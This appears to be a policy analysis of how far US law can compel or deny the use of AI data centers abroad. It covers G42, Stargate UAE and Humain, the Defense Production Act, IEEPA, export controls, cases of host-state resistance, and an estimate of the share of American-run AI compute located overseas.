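
G42 had already changed its business once to keep access to American technology. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company for a minority stake and a board seat. The same year G42 gave up its Huawei equipment and a stake in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. Microsoft and G42 said the investment was backed by a binding agreement that gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about the secure use of AI. They do not appear to have published the agreement, so its inspection rights and penalties, if it has any, are unknown.

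A minority shareholder with one director cannot order G42 to do much. The arrangement seems to have worked because G42 wanted chips and cloud services that only American companies could sell it, and the US government had a say in whether they could. That kind of influence is useful for keeping Chinese equipment out but less suited to taking control of G42's machines. The only threat behind it is to stop future sales, and a company that has just received what it needs can tolerate that threat for a year or two.

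Microsoft also runs its own cloud services in the Emirates. It plans to spend more than $7.9 billion there from 2026 to 2029, bringing its total since 2023 to $15.2 billion. A US government order would apply more readily to this capacity than to G42's. Microsoft's capacity gets much less attention than Stargate UAE, possibly because it is in ordinary, unnamed cloud data centers.

### Could G42 become an American company?

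G42 and Core42 have their place on the list for less than nine months. BIS wrote in the introduction to the July rule that if the two "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027", they will have to apply to keep their approved status. BIS did not define "U.S. companies". American export control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language in a rule and did not know whether to take it seriously.

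Under the binding text in the Federal Register, however, the authorization for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, whether or not G42 becomes a US company. Read strictly, this means G42 could reincorporate in Delaware and still lose its status if BIS did nothing, or stay Emirati and keep it if BIS approved a fresh application. The decision lies with BIS in both cases, and the clause about becoming a US company is mainly an indication of what BIS would prefer.

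Three versions of a conversion have come up, and they would give the US government very different amounts of control.

Incorporating the parent company in an American state would be the easiest option. Congress and the courts would then have authority over the company, but Sheikh Tahnoun could still control it, and nearly all of its staff and equipment could stay in Abu Dhabi. US marshals could seize only a small amount of its property. Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 MW to 60 MW and has leased another 20 MW in Minneapolis, for a combined capacity less than half that of Stargate UAE's first phase.

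Selling a majority stake to American companies would go much further. The new owners could appoint the board and replace the managers, so G42's machines abroad would in effect become US-operated. The utilities, the police and the air force would still be Emirati.

Under the remaining option, G42 would put its most sensitive operations in a separate unit with an American-controlled board and keep the rest. How much control this gave Washington would depend on what went into the unit. If the unit held the administrator credentials for the chips, the arrangement might give Washington nearly as much control as a majority sale.

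In July the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين*. On 4 September Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake, but it named no buyers, and no deal followed in September or October. Without committing to a sale, G42 told EnterpriseAM that it already has American shareholders and entities and continuously assesses its options.

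A sale would make G42 less appealing to its customers. It markets "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, promising that they can use its computers with as much legal and political control as if they owned them. American law enforcement with a warrant can demand data from American companies wherever they store it. That legal reach would make G42 useful to an American national project, but G42's customers pay to avoid it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, said that a conversion would "fatally compromise" G42's pitch.

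June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to keep its present status rather than restructure the company. She is probably right, because the rule lets G42 reapply, the Emirates supported the United States in the war with Iran, and Microsoft and Silver Lake have both invested in G42 and have allies in Washington. But an administration that took a tenth of Intel and a golden share in U.S. Steel might use the deadline to ask for equity. It might also use the renewal as leverage in negotiations over the $1.4 trillion that the UAE has pledged to invest in America.

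### Saudi Arabia's licence

Humain and G42 both received approval in November 2025 for the same number of chips. Since then the UAE has moved to a standing status under the export regulations, while Humain still depends on a licence, which the US government can revoke for a specific product or user. Park told EnterpriseAM that such permission "may be ephemeral".

G42's exemption expires in April, so the gap is narrower for G42 than it looks. Only the UAE's government agencies and the eight American companies have a standing exemption. Those eight companies have no equivalent exemption by name in Saudi Arabia.

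Humain's licence also covers only a fraction of its plans. 35,000 GB300 chips would use about 70 MW, based on Epoch AI's figures for Stargate UAE, and Humain has announced 500 MW. It will need further US approval for the rest, and American officials can set conditions each time it applies. They have less leverage once chips are installed. Revoking the licence would stop further deliveries and might make repairs difficult, but it would not return the installed chips to the United States.

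Park offers several reasons why the Emirates did better. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since September 2024, a status it shares only with India, while Saudi Arabia is a Major Non-NATO Ally. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities against smuggling, and it is unclear whether Humain has a similar arrangement. The Emirati framework was six months older than the Saudi one, although she gives this little weight. Ties to China do not clearly distinguish the two countries, because Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since September 2023 and Emirati state funds still invest in China.

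The larger unknown is who would operate Humain's data centers. If Humain runs them itself, they will be abroad and not US-operated. They would be more like Stargate UAE if an American cloud company operated in the same buildings.

### The strikes of March 2026

Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain on 1 March 2026, in response to the American campaign Operation Epic Fury. Amazon confirmed that the strikes damaged structures and interrupted power, and said that fire suppression systems caused water damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that they attacked the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work.

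Amazon divides each cloud region into zones, which are separate groups of data centers, so that customers can keep copies of their data in more than one. The strikes damaged two of the zones in the UAE. In September, six months later, Amazon said it could not restore access to resources and data that customers had held only in one of them, according to EnterpriseAM.

Amazon owned and ran these facilities, which on paper is about as much American control as a foreign site can have, but that control did not help. A company with data centers around the world can move its customers elsewhere, and a lab could protect a training run by regularly copying the model to another country. If the chips were lost, though, the run could not resume until there was free capacity elsewhere, so the project would need to have kept some in reserve.

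Stargate UAE may be more exposed than Amazon's buildings were. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it stands near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war. Khazna says that all its existing data centers kept running throughout the war. The plans for the campus now include interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete, and officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as military data. Even with better defenses, OpenAI and any American project there would depend on Emirati utilities for power and, unless American forces defended the campus, on the Emirati armed forces for protection. Brookings notes that no agreement with a host government can guarantee the physical safety of a data center. In October a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, Mohsen Rezaei, warned that AI facilities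 across the region could be targets again if the fighting resumed.

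## What can US law compel at a data center abroad?

US law gives the government strong powers to cut off a data center abroad from chips, software and customers, but weak powers to make it serve a national project. The government has to act through orders to American companies and conditions on American technology. Congress wrote the relevant statutes with factories, banks and exporters in mind, so lawyers could argue for a long time about how they apply to a rented GPU cluster.

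*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes data center operators as "jurisdictional hooks" through which a government can claim authority over sites abroad. When the host state makes a competing claim, the outcome depends on each government's enforcement power, the operator's cooperation and any agreements between the two governments.

American companies usually operate abroad through subsidiaries. Unlike a foreign branch, which is legally part of the American company, a subsidiary is a separate company with its own directors, and it normally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated. Some US statutes bind foreign subsidiaries and others probably don't, but the government can almost always give the order to the American parent, which can carry it out through its shareholder votes and its passwords to the subsidiary's systems.

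### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is the obvious statute for a national project. Its Title I lets the government place priority orders and allocate materials, services and facilities. Cloud computing is a service and a data center is a facility, so the wording seems to cover both, at least inside the United States.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists two findings the President must make: that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Under the statute, these findings apply to controls on the general distribution of a material to civilians. One priority order to one cloud company probably wouldn't require them, but allocating most of the country's AI chips probably would.

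Neither power lets the government take property. The original 1950 act included a power to requisition it, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952, the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress, so a president could not easily take property by decree. A cloud company that receives a priority order keeps its chips and gets paid. If it refuses the order, it risks a fine of up to $10,000 and its executives risk up to a year in prison, but the most serious risk for a company with billions in revenue is that a court can order it to comply.

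The Act probably does not bind the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. It does not clearly say that it does, and American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress indicated otherwise. The Pentagon's practice also suggests that the priority power stops at the border. When it wants foreign suppliers to put American orders first, it negotiates non-binding "security of supply arrangements" with their governments, including those of Britain, Finland and Japan. It would have little need for these arrangements if its orders already bound companies there. The argument for applying the Act to an American-owned subsidiary is stronger than for an unrelated foreign supplier.

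An order to the parent company avoids much of this difficulty. The President can address a priority order to any company he finds capable of filling it, and a Texas cloud company that controls machines in Finland is arguably capable of supplying computing from them. The company might object that its Finnish subsidiary has promised those machines to someone else. Section 707 of the Act protects a company from liability for breaking other contracts to obey an order, but a Finnish court would not have to honor that protection.

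The main powers are due to expire on 11 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of its text for the autumn funding act, moved the date from 30 September. President Trump signed the act on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). A further extension would probably be included in the next funding act. Congress had not agreed on that act at the end of November, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*.

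A lapse in the Defense Production Act would hinder a national project but not stop it. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, agencies could not sign new priority contracts during that time, but they could arguably still place new orders under existing ones, and Section 707 stayed in force. An administration that expected a lapse could therefore sign broad contracts with the cloud companies beforehand and place the orders later.

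A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 but restrict the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but in August the Congressional Research Service found no Senate counterpart. The restriction might not hinder a national project much, since the President can declare a national emergency himself.

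### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. The President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if the property or the person handling it is subject to US jurisdiction. Criminal penalties go up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far above those in the Defense Production Act.

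The statute also lets the President "direct and compel" the use or transfer of property in which a foreigner has an interest. This is the closest American law comes to a power to commandeer a foreign-owned cluster. If a Gulf company owns the chips and an American company administers them, a government lawyer could argue that the President can direct the American company to run the project's jobs, because the chips are foreign-owned property and the company is subject to US jurisdiction.

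A partial precedent dates from January 1981, when President Carter used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to order American banks to transfer frozen Iranian assets, including deposits at their overseas branches. The Supreme Court upheld the main transfer orders that summer in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*. But Carter was carrying out a settlement that Iran had accepted, which is quite different from forcing a friendly country's company to lend its computers. The Court also read the Act narrowly in February 2026, when it held that the power to regulate imports does not include a power to impose tariffs.

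The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allows outright confiscation only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from those who took part in or aided the hostilities or attack. The Emirates, Japan and Finland do not meet these conditions. Most sanctions rules cover an American company's foreign branches but not its separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries. The Treasury extended its Iran sanctions rules to foreign subsidiaries in 2012, so it could presumably write a similar rule for data centers if the President declared a suitable emergency.

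### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 works differently because its controls attach to the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) cites the Act's three main subjects: exports, which are shipments out of the United States; reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another; and transfers within a country, which change the user or use without crossing a border. Many chips made in Taiwan also fall under these controls because their makers rely on American technology.

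A Malaysian company with no American shareholders, staff or bank accounts may therefore need the US government's permission to sell its Nvidia chips to another company in Malaysia. That is more authority over foreigners than the Defense Production Act gives. But BIS can use a licence requirement only to forbid the company to move its chips, not to make it run a training job.

Software updates and spare parts are exports too, so BIS can require licences for them and refuse to grant them. A refusal would degrade a large cluster only slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs in 54 days. Even if every faulty GPU had needed replacing, which is unlikely, the failure rate would have been about 6% a year. The owner of an embargoed cluster could take parts from some machines to repair others and keep most of it running for several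 years, by which time the chips would be outdated.

On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance reaffirming its chip controls on companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026) notes that the guidance does not require legitimate data center operators to stop using or servicing such chips "until further notice". BIS evidently wants to keep open the option of ordering operators to switch off chips that are already running. Its firmest legal ground for such an order is an existing rule against using or servicing illegally exported goods. Chips that arrived lawfully would be harder to target.

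BIS has the most influence before it approves a shipment. Its January 2026 rule on sales of chips such as the Nvidia H200 to China requires applicants to list certain remote users, including any in China, Russia or Iran, and the buyer to screen its cloud customers. In principle, BIS could add other conditions to licences for friendlier countries. It could require an American operator, as it has been moving towards doing in the Emirates, or even ask for priority access to the computing capacity in an emergency. It would be much harder to get a host state to accept the emergency condition, and neither condition would apply to chips that had already shipped without it.

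### Remote access and location checks

Renting a chip over the internet moves no hardware, and BIS does not treat cloud services as exports, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A Chinese company that cannot buy a particular chip may therefore be able to rent it in Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 in January 2026, would let BIS require licences for remote use and penalize violations.

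Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version the month before, arguing that current law does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank IAPS, supports the idea but calls the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. The act was still a bill in late June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

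The new power would help a national project keep rivals off foreign clusters, but it would not give the project the capacity those rivals had been using.

Another bill, the Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is to send the chip a challenge and time its signed reply. If the round trip through optical fibre takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 km away. Location checks would help BIS find smuggled chips and notice when an owner moved a cluster, but they would not let the US government control what the chips compute.

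### The CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act of 2018 followed a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. It requires American providers of communications and cloud services to hand over customer data in their possession, custody or control, wherever they store it. Investigators still need the appropriate warrant, court order or subpoena. In limited circumstances, a provider can challenge a demand that conflicts with the law of a country that has a data agreement with the United States, such as Britain.

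The Act covers data and gives the government no right to computing time. A national project would not need the Act to recover an American lab's models either. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a lab could copy from Abu Dhabi to Texas in under half an hour over a 10-gigabit connection. The chips that run the model would be hard to bring back to the United States.

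### Denying a site and commandeering it

Denying a site means stopping someone from using it or making it less useful, while commandeering it means making it run the US government's own work. The table lists what the government might want from a foreign data center, starting with the easiest.

| Aim | Main legal basis | Whose cooperation Washington needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new chips from arriving | Export controls | Chip makers and exporters |
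| Cut off parts and software updates | Export controls | Suppliers |
| Make an American operator lock out a customer | IEEPA | The operator |
| Make an American operator run the project's jobs | Defense Production Act order to the parent | The operator, local staff, power company and host state |
| Make a foreign operator run the project's jobs | None, apart from contract | The operator and everyone it depends on |
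| Ship the chips to the United States | None, apart from purchase | The owner and the host state |

The US government can also use denial as a threat. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken the terms of an earlier settlement. Within weeks ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. To get the ban lifted, it paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors chosen by the US government. The government had no legal right to appoint anyone at ZTE, but the ban gave it considerable control over the company.

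So export controls can help the US take control of foreign compute. But the owner of a finished data center doesn't need American components every week, as ZTE did. The threat of cutting off exports would carry most weight with a company that was still waiting for most of its chips, like Humain or G42 today. A government that saw the US commandeer a neighbor's cluster would also have a reason to buy Chinese chips, even if they were worse.

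### When host states resisted

European governments and courts have told American-owned companies several times to ignore US government orders. The best-known dispute began after Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981. The Reagan administration restricted sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. In June 1982 the administration extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that made equipment under American licences.

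Sensor Nederland, a subsidiary of an American company in Houston, had agreed to supply 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments used in seismic surveys, to Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles for use in the Soviet Union. Sensor refused to deliver them because of the American ban, and the French buyer sued. In September 1982 the president of the district court in The Hague ruled that Sensor was a Dutch company because it was incorporated in the Netherlands. He also found that the United States could not justify the ban on other grounds, such as harmful effects on American territory. He ordered Sensor to deliver by 18 October or pay 10,000 guilders a day.

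Dresser France, whose parent company was in Dallas, had made compressors for the Soviet pipeline. In August 1982 the French government, without waiting for a court ruling, used its requisition powers to order the company to deliver them. Three left Le Havre a few days later. The Commerce Department responded by barring Dresser France from receiving American goods and technology. According to accounts from the time, the parent also cut the French plant off from its engineering database in Pittsburgh. The compressors still reached the Soviet Union, and Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

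An earlier French case, *Fruehauf v. Massardy*, shows how a host state can take control of a subsidiary away from its American parent. An American trailer maker owned two-thirds of Fruehauf-France, which had agreed to build 60 trailers for Berliet, a French truck company that planned to sell them to China. In January 1965 the US Treasury told the American parent to stop the deal. The subsidiary's French directors went to a local commercial court, which appointed a temporary administrator to run the company and complete the order. An appeals court in Paris upheld the appointment in May, reasoning that cancellation would ruin the company and put more than 600 people out of work. The Treasury then dropped the matter because the American parent no longer controlled the subsidiary.

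In each case, the US government was only trying to stop a delivery, which should have been easy. It failed because the goods, or the workers and equipment needed to finish them, were already in Europe. An order to run a months-long training job would need the same local cooperation for much longer.

The US government would also have more leverage over a data center abroad than over a trailer factory. Fruehauf's French workers could build trailers without help from the US parent in Detroit. If a court-appointed administrator took charge of an American cloud company's Finnish data center, the administrator would have the building and the chips, but engineers in Texas could revoke the passwords, erase the disks and withdraw the software that manages the machines. The equivalent step in 1982 was cutting off access to the database in Pittsburgh, which came too late to stop the shipment of the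 compressors.

These disputes also make resistance look more common than it is, because most subsidiaries that receive such orders presumably obey without going to court. Europe was also defending trade it wanted, and a government might see less reason to fight for an American lab's right to keep its rented chips.

### How a host state could respond

A blocking statute makes it illegal to obey certain foreign laws. The European Union adopted one in 1996, mainly against American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It applies only to the foreign laws listed in its annex. The Defense Production Act is not listed, so the EU would have to amend the annex before the statute could block orders under that act. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 is more flexible, because a minister can simply direct companies not to comply. British ministers used it during the pipeline dispute.

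Blocking statutes have not been very effective at stopping companies that depend on the American market from complying with US law. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU added them to the list of foreign laws that its blocking statute forbids EU companies to follow. Total, the French oil company, left its Iranian gas project anyway. Amazon and Microsoft, as American companies, would have even more reason to comply.

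Seizure is a stronger measure. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency supply law to let a minister block decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. A court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive and put nearly all the shares under a trustee. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers ran short of chips, and the Dutch minister suspended his order in November. An allied government was willing to take temporary control of a foreign-owned technology company within days, but it could do little about the part of the business in another country. Washington would face the same problem with a cluster abroad.

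A host state might not need a special law to block an American order, since it can already restrict a data center's electricity and permits. Local technicians are also subject to its courts. If a judge or minister told them not to carry out the order, few would risk prosecution for a US company.

The American company might then argue that foreign law compelled its conduct. US courts have sometimes accepted this defense, usually when the foreign government actually required the act and punished disobedience. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law* states that a country generally may not require someone to do something in another country that is illegal there.

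This rule is difficult to apply to commands sent remotely. If an engineer in Dallas reassigns machines in Finland, the act might have taken place in Texas, where the engineer typed the command, or in Finland, where the machines are. An American judge could plausibly choose Texas and a Finnish judge Finland. Even if the American court sided with the company, the defense would only excuse the company from punishment, and the project would still not have the computers.

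### Following one order

Suppose the President orders a San Francisco lab to hand a 200 MW cluster in Finland to a national project. At the ratio of computing power to electrical power that Epoch AI expects for Stargate UAE, the cluster would hold the equivalent of about 250,000 H100 chips. A Texas cloud company owns the building and the chips through a Finnish subsidiary, and the lab rents all of the capacity.

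The lab can give up its contract, but only the operator, the Texas company, can reassign the machines, so the government would also have to send it a priority order. The company would give the lab time to save its work, then remove the lab's access, clear the disks and set up the project's accounts. If the technicians in Finland cooperated, this could take days or weeks.

If Finland consented, the project would have its 200 MW, and the legal uncertainty about subsidiaries would hardly matter. Finland might ask for something in return, such as guaranteed capacity for its own hospitals and universities. It might also do nothing, which would be enough as long as nobody sued.

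If Finland objected, it could follow the French example and have a court put an administrator in charge of the subsidiary. The Texas company could then leave the machines running for the administrator or lock them remotely, and under an American order it would probably lock them. Finland would be left with the hardware, which it might get working again with other software. American law would have denied the site to everyone else for a while, but the lab would have lost its cluster and the project would have gained no compute.

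Suppose a Malaysian company owns and operates a cluster in Malaysia, and a US lab has a five-year contract for all of its capacity. Because no US company owns or operates the cluster, the US government can use the Defense Production Act only to give orders to the lab. If the contract forbids the lab to transfer its rights, a US order does not remove that restriction under Malaysian law.

A simpler option would be for the lab to keep the contract and run the project's jobs itself, as a service to the US government. It already has the accounts, and from outside, a training job for the government looks much like any other. The contract might forbid this, depending on its terms about permitted uses and end customers. The Malaysian company might not notice for a while, and might not object as long as it was paid.

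But the project would run on machines that a foreign company can open, watch and unplug. That nearly disqualifies the cluster for proposals whose main purpose is to protect models from espionage. The government could use it for less sensitive work, such as answering ordinary users' questions, and move secret training to the United States.

If the Malaysian company objected, it could suspend the accounts within minutes. BIS could refuse to license its next chips, and the President could impose sanctions under IEEPA. Those threats might work if the company had another 800 MW on order, but if the cluster was complete, the company could look for a new tenant. Because BIS does not treat cloud services as exports, the new tenant could be Chinese, unless the original licence or another US rule prohibited it. The lab might also still owe several years' rent, since Section 707 would not bind a Malaysian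 court or an arbitration panel in Singapore.

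## What share of the capacity lies outside US legal reach?

Probably about a tenth of the AI compute that American companies run is outside the United States. Nobody has published this share, so this figure combines Epoch AI's estimate of where the chips are with a study of who operates data centers in other countries. How much of the capacity is beyond US legal reach depends on whether "reach" covers only US soil, also covers American operators abroad, or means the power to make the machines run.

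### The study of 775 projects

Richardson and colleagues wanted to know how often the US government could use an American operator to claim authority over a foreign data center. In the spring and summer of 2024, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or national clouds. When the results were unclear or empty, they searched Google and industry databases. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, some running and some only planned, and checked every entry by hand.

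A company counted as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it, but not if it had only lent money or sold hardware.

Few of the projects disclose how many chips they have, so Richardson and colleagues used investment value as a proxy. They assumed that a $2 billion data center has about twice the computing capacity of a $1 billion one. The projects had a combined recorded value of $360 billion.

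| Operator | All projects | Value of all projects | AI projects | Value of AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company from the host state (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

(The published percentages are rounded and do not all add up to 100.)

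American companies run less than a fifth of the projects, but these account for almost half of the total value because they are on average about four times as large as the others. By value, American companies were the only identified operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight. In India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, the researchers found more than $10 billion of projects without any identifiable American or Chinese operator.

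The main gap in the data is the 36% of value with no known operator. American companies account for about 75% of the value where the operator is known, so Richardson and colleagues suspect that the 48% figure for the US share is too low. It probably is, but the unidentified projects may not resemble the others. The researchers started from a list of well-known cloud companies, which made Microsoft easier to spot than a small local firm, and a developer that had signed Microsoft would usually want to announce it. The US share would be 84% if every unidentified operator were American, but a figure in the lower half of the 48–84% range seems more likely.

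### From investment to computing power

The following estimate is original arithmetic from published inputs. Let *a* be the share of the world's AI compute on US soil, *c* the share in China, and *u* the part of the remaining compute that US companies operate. The part of American-run compute that is abroad is then:

**u(1 − a − c) / (a + u(1 − a − c))**

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that 72% of compute is in the United States (*a* = 0.72) and about 10% is in China (*c* ≈ 0.10), which leaves about 18% in other countries. If US companies operate all of the compute in the United States and 48% of the compute in those other countries, they operate 80.6% of the total, including 8.6% that is abroad. About 11% of the compute they operate is therefore outside the United States.

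| Assumption about US operators outside the US and China | u | Part of American-run compute that is abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Their share of the value of all projects | 0.48 | 11% |
| Their share of the value of AI projects | 0.56 | 12% |
| Their share where the operator is known | 0.75 | 16% |
| All unidentified operators are American too | 0.84 | 17% |
| They operate everything | 1.00 | 20% |

By Epoch's figures, even if American companies operated every data center outside the US and China, only a fifth of their compute would be abroad. This limits how much the uncertainty about who operates these data centers matters.

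The result is more sensitive to the share on US soil. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the older count of known clusters, put 75% in the United States and 15% in China. That leaves 10% for everywhere else and lowers the foreign part of American-run compute to 6% or 7%, or 12% at most.

### Weaknesses of the estimate

**The two sources cover different periods.** Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, and their July 2026 version still gives 48%. Epoch's location figures include chips that companies bought in 2025 and 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the cumulative total grew at the same rate, it grew about sixfold in two years, so companies bought more than four-fifths of today's AI compute after the data collection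 ended.

Stargate UAE, announced in May 2025, is too recent to be in the study. Its estimated full cost of $37.9 billion is about a tenth of the value of all 775 projects. Counting it as a US-operated site would raise *u*, the study's main result, from 48% to 53%, while counting it as G42's would lower *u* to 43%. The foreign part of American-run compute would change little, coming to 12% in the first case and 10% in the second.

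**Many of the projects were only plans.** Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers for 12% of the projects, and for 30% of those in Malaysia. If American companies finish more of what they announce than local developers do, their share of working capacity is higher than 48%. Planned projects are also hard to date. Federal Reserve staff who charted planned AI clusters up to 2030 had to include smaller projects with no date in the 2030 total, and left China out for lack of information.

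**Money is a rough measure of compute.** Richardson and colleagues note that large buyers get discounts and that construction costs differ between countries. A bigger problem is that a billion dollars spent on ordinary cloud storage buys far fewer AI chips than a billion spent on a GPU cluster. The figure for AI projects (56%) partly avoids this problem, but it depends on how journalists and companies described each project, and operators had a strong incentive to mention AI in 2024.

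**Some of the 775 projects are in China.** The formula applies *u* only to countries other than the US and China, but the study's 48% also covers projects in China. Chinese companies' projects at home make up about 4% of the total value. Excluding them raises the US share to 50% but leaves the result at 11%. The available figures do not show how much of the unidentified value is in China.

Smuggled chips could matter slightly more. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly 3% of all the AI compute sold by then. If customs records list those chips under other countries, China's share is closer to 13%, and about 9% of American-run compute is abroad.

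**Foreign companies run some capacity on US soil.** The formula counts all 72% as American-run, including the machines that G42's cloud company has in New York. If foreign companies ran a twentieth of US capacity, the part of American-run compute that is abroad would still round to 11%. Foreign ownership of the buildings would not change the result. OpenAI agreed in August 2026 to lease a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, which SoftBank owns (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). If that campus is in the United States, where SB Energy develops its projects, it will be within reach of American courts whoever owns SB Energy.

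**Frontier compute may be distributed differently from other AI compute.** The formula covers all AI chips, including those used to rank advertisements or serve small developers. The largest single sites are in the United States, as are the four sites that Epoch AI names as holders of the record for computing capacity since August 2024.

The available evidence on individual labs suggests the same. About nine-tenths of xAI's capacity was in Memphis at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates Anthropic's total capacity at 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% range from 842,000 to 1.72 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) places 470,000 of this at New Carlisle and lists an Amazon site in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e, that probably also serves Anthropic. If it does, the two sites make up 56% of Anthropic's capacity, and the other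 44% could be in the US or abroad.

Compute for training frontier models is therefore probably more concentrated in the United States than AI compute in general. This may not be true of the compute that runs finished models for customers, since cloud companies serve those models from many countries.

Together, these corrections mostly move the result by a percentage point or two either way. About 10% is a reasonable central guess for all American-run AI compute, but the estimate isn't precise enough to justify a decimal place.

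### Three meanings of "reach"

Under the narrowest definition, US legal reach covers only data centers on US soil. These hold 72% of the world's AI compute, leaving 28% outside US reach, including China's 10%.

If US legal reach also includes all the compute that US companies run abroad, the share within reach rises by 9 to 10 percentage points, to 81% to 82%. The remaining 18% to 19% is the 10% in China and the 8% to 9% that non-US companies run elsewhere abroad.

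A national project would need to be able to make the machines run, which is a stricter test. An order to an American operator does not secure a foreign site if the host state objects. The United States can therefore count on only the 72% of capacity at home if no host state consents, and on the same 81% to 82% as before if every host state lets American operators comply.

| Meaning of reach | World AI compute within reach | World AI compute outside reach | American-run compute outside reach |
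|---|---|---|---|
| US territory | 72% | 28% | 11–12% (at most 20%) |
| US territory and US operators abroad | 81–82% (at most 90%) | 18–19% (at least 10%) | None |
| Power to make the machines run | 72% if all host states refuse, 81–82% if all consent | 18–28% | 0–12% (at most 20%) |

The main ranges use *u* between 0.48 and 0.56, and the limits in brackets use *u* = 1.

Richardson and colleagues calculated reach in the second sense, counting territory and operators together. They got 76% of global compute, or up to 80% for AI data centers, close to the 81% to 82% above. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because their figures put much more of American-run compute abroad, 29% to 32% instead of 11% to 12%. They took the 54% share on US soil from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, and added American operators' share of the other 46%.

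Two estimates can therefore agree on the total and still have very different implications for a national project. Synergy's figure comes from a count of hyperscale data centers, which also store files, host websites and run business software. Companies have reasons to put such services near their customers, so this capacity is likely more spread out than AI chips. Epoch's 72% is the better input here because it measures AI chips. But if the customs method missed many chips outside the US, the foreign part would be considerably larger than a tenth.

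Richardson and colleagues were also more concerned with regulation than with seizure. They suggest that operators could keep records of who uses their chips, check whether AI companies keep their commitments, and enforce rules on compute. An operator can do much of this from its headquarters, so it makes sense for a regulator to measure its reach by the operators under its jurisdiction. Even then, the researchers expect the US government would have to negotiate its claims with the host states.

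Some companies on the study's list of operators could not run a training job even if ordered to. One is Equinix, which mainly provides colocation, as Khazna does in Abu Dhabi. Equinix could turn off the electricity but would not normally have the passwords to its customers' servers. American companies could therefore use a somewhat smaller share of foreign compute than the study counts them as operating, even with a friendly host state.

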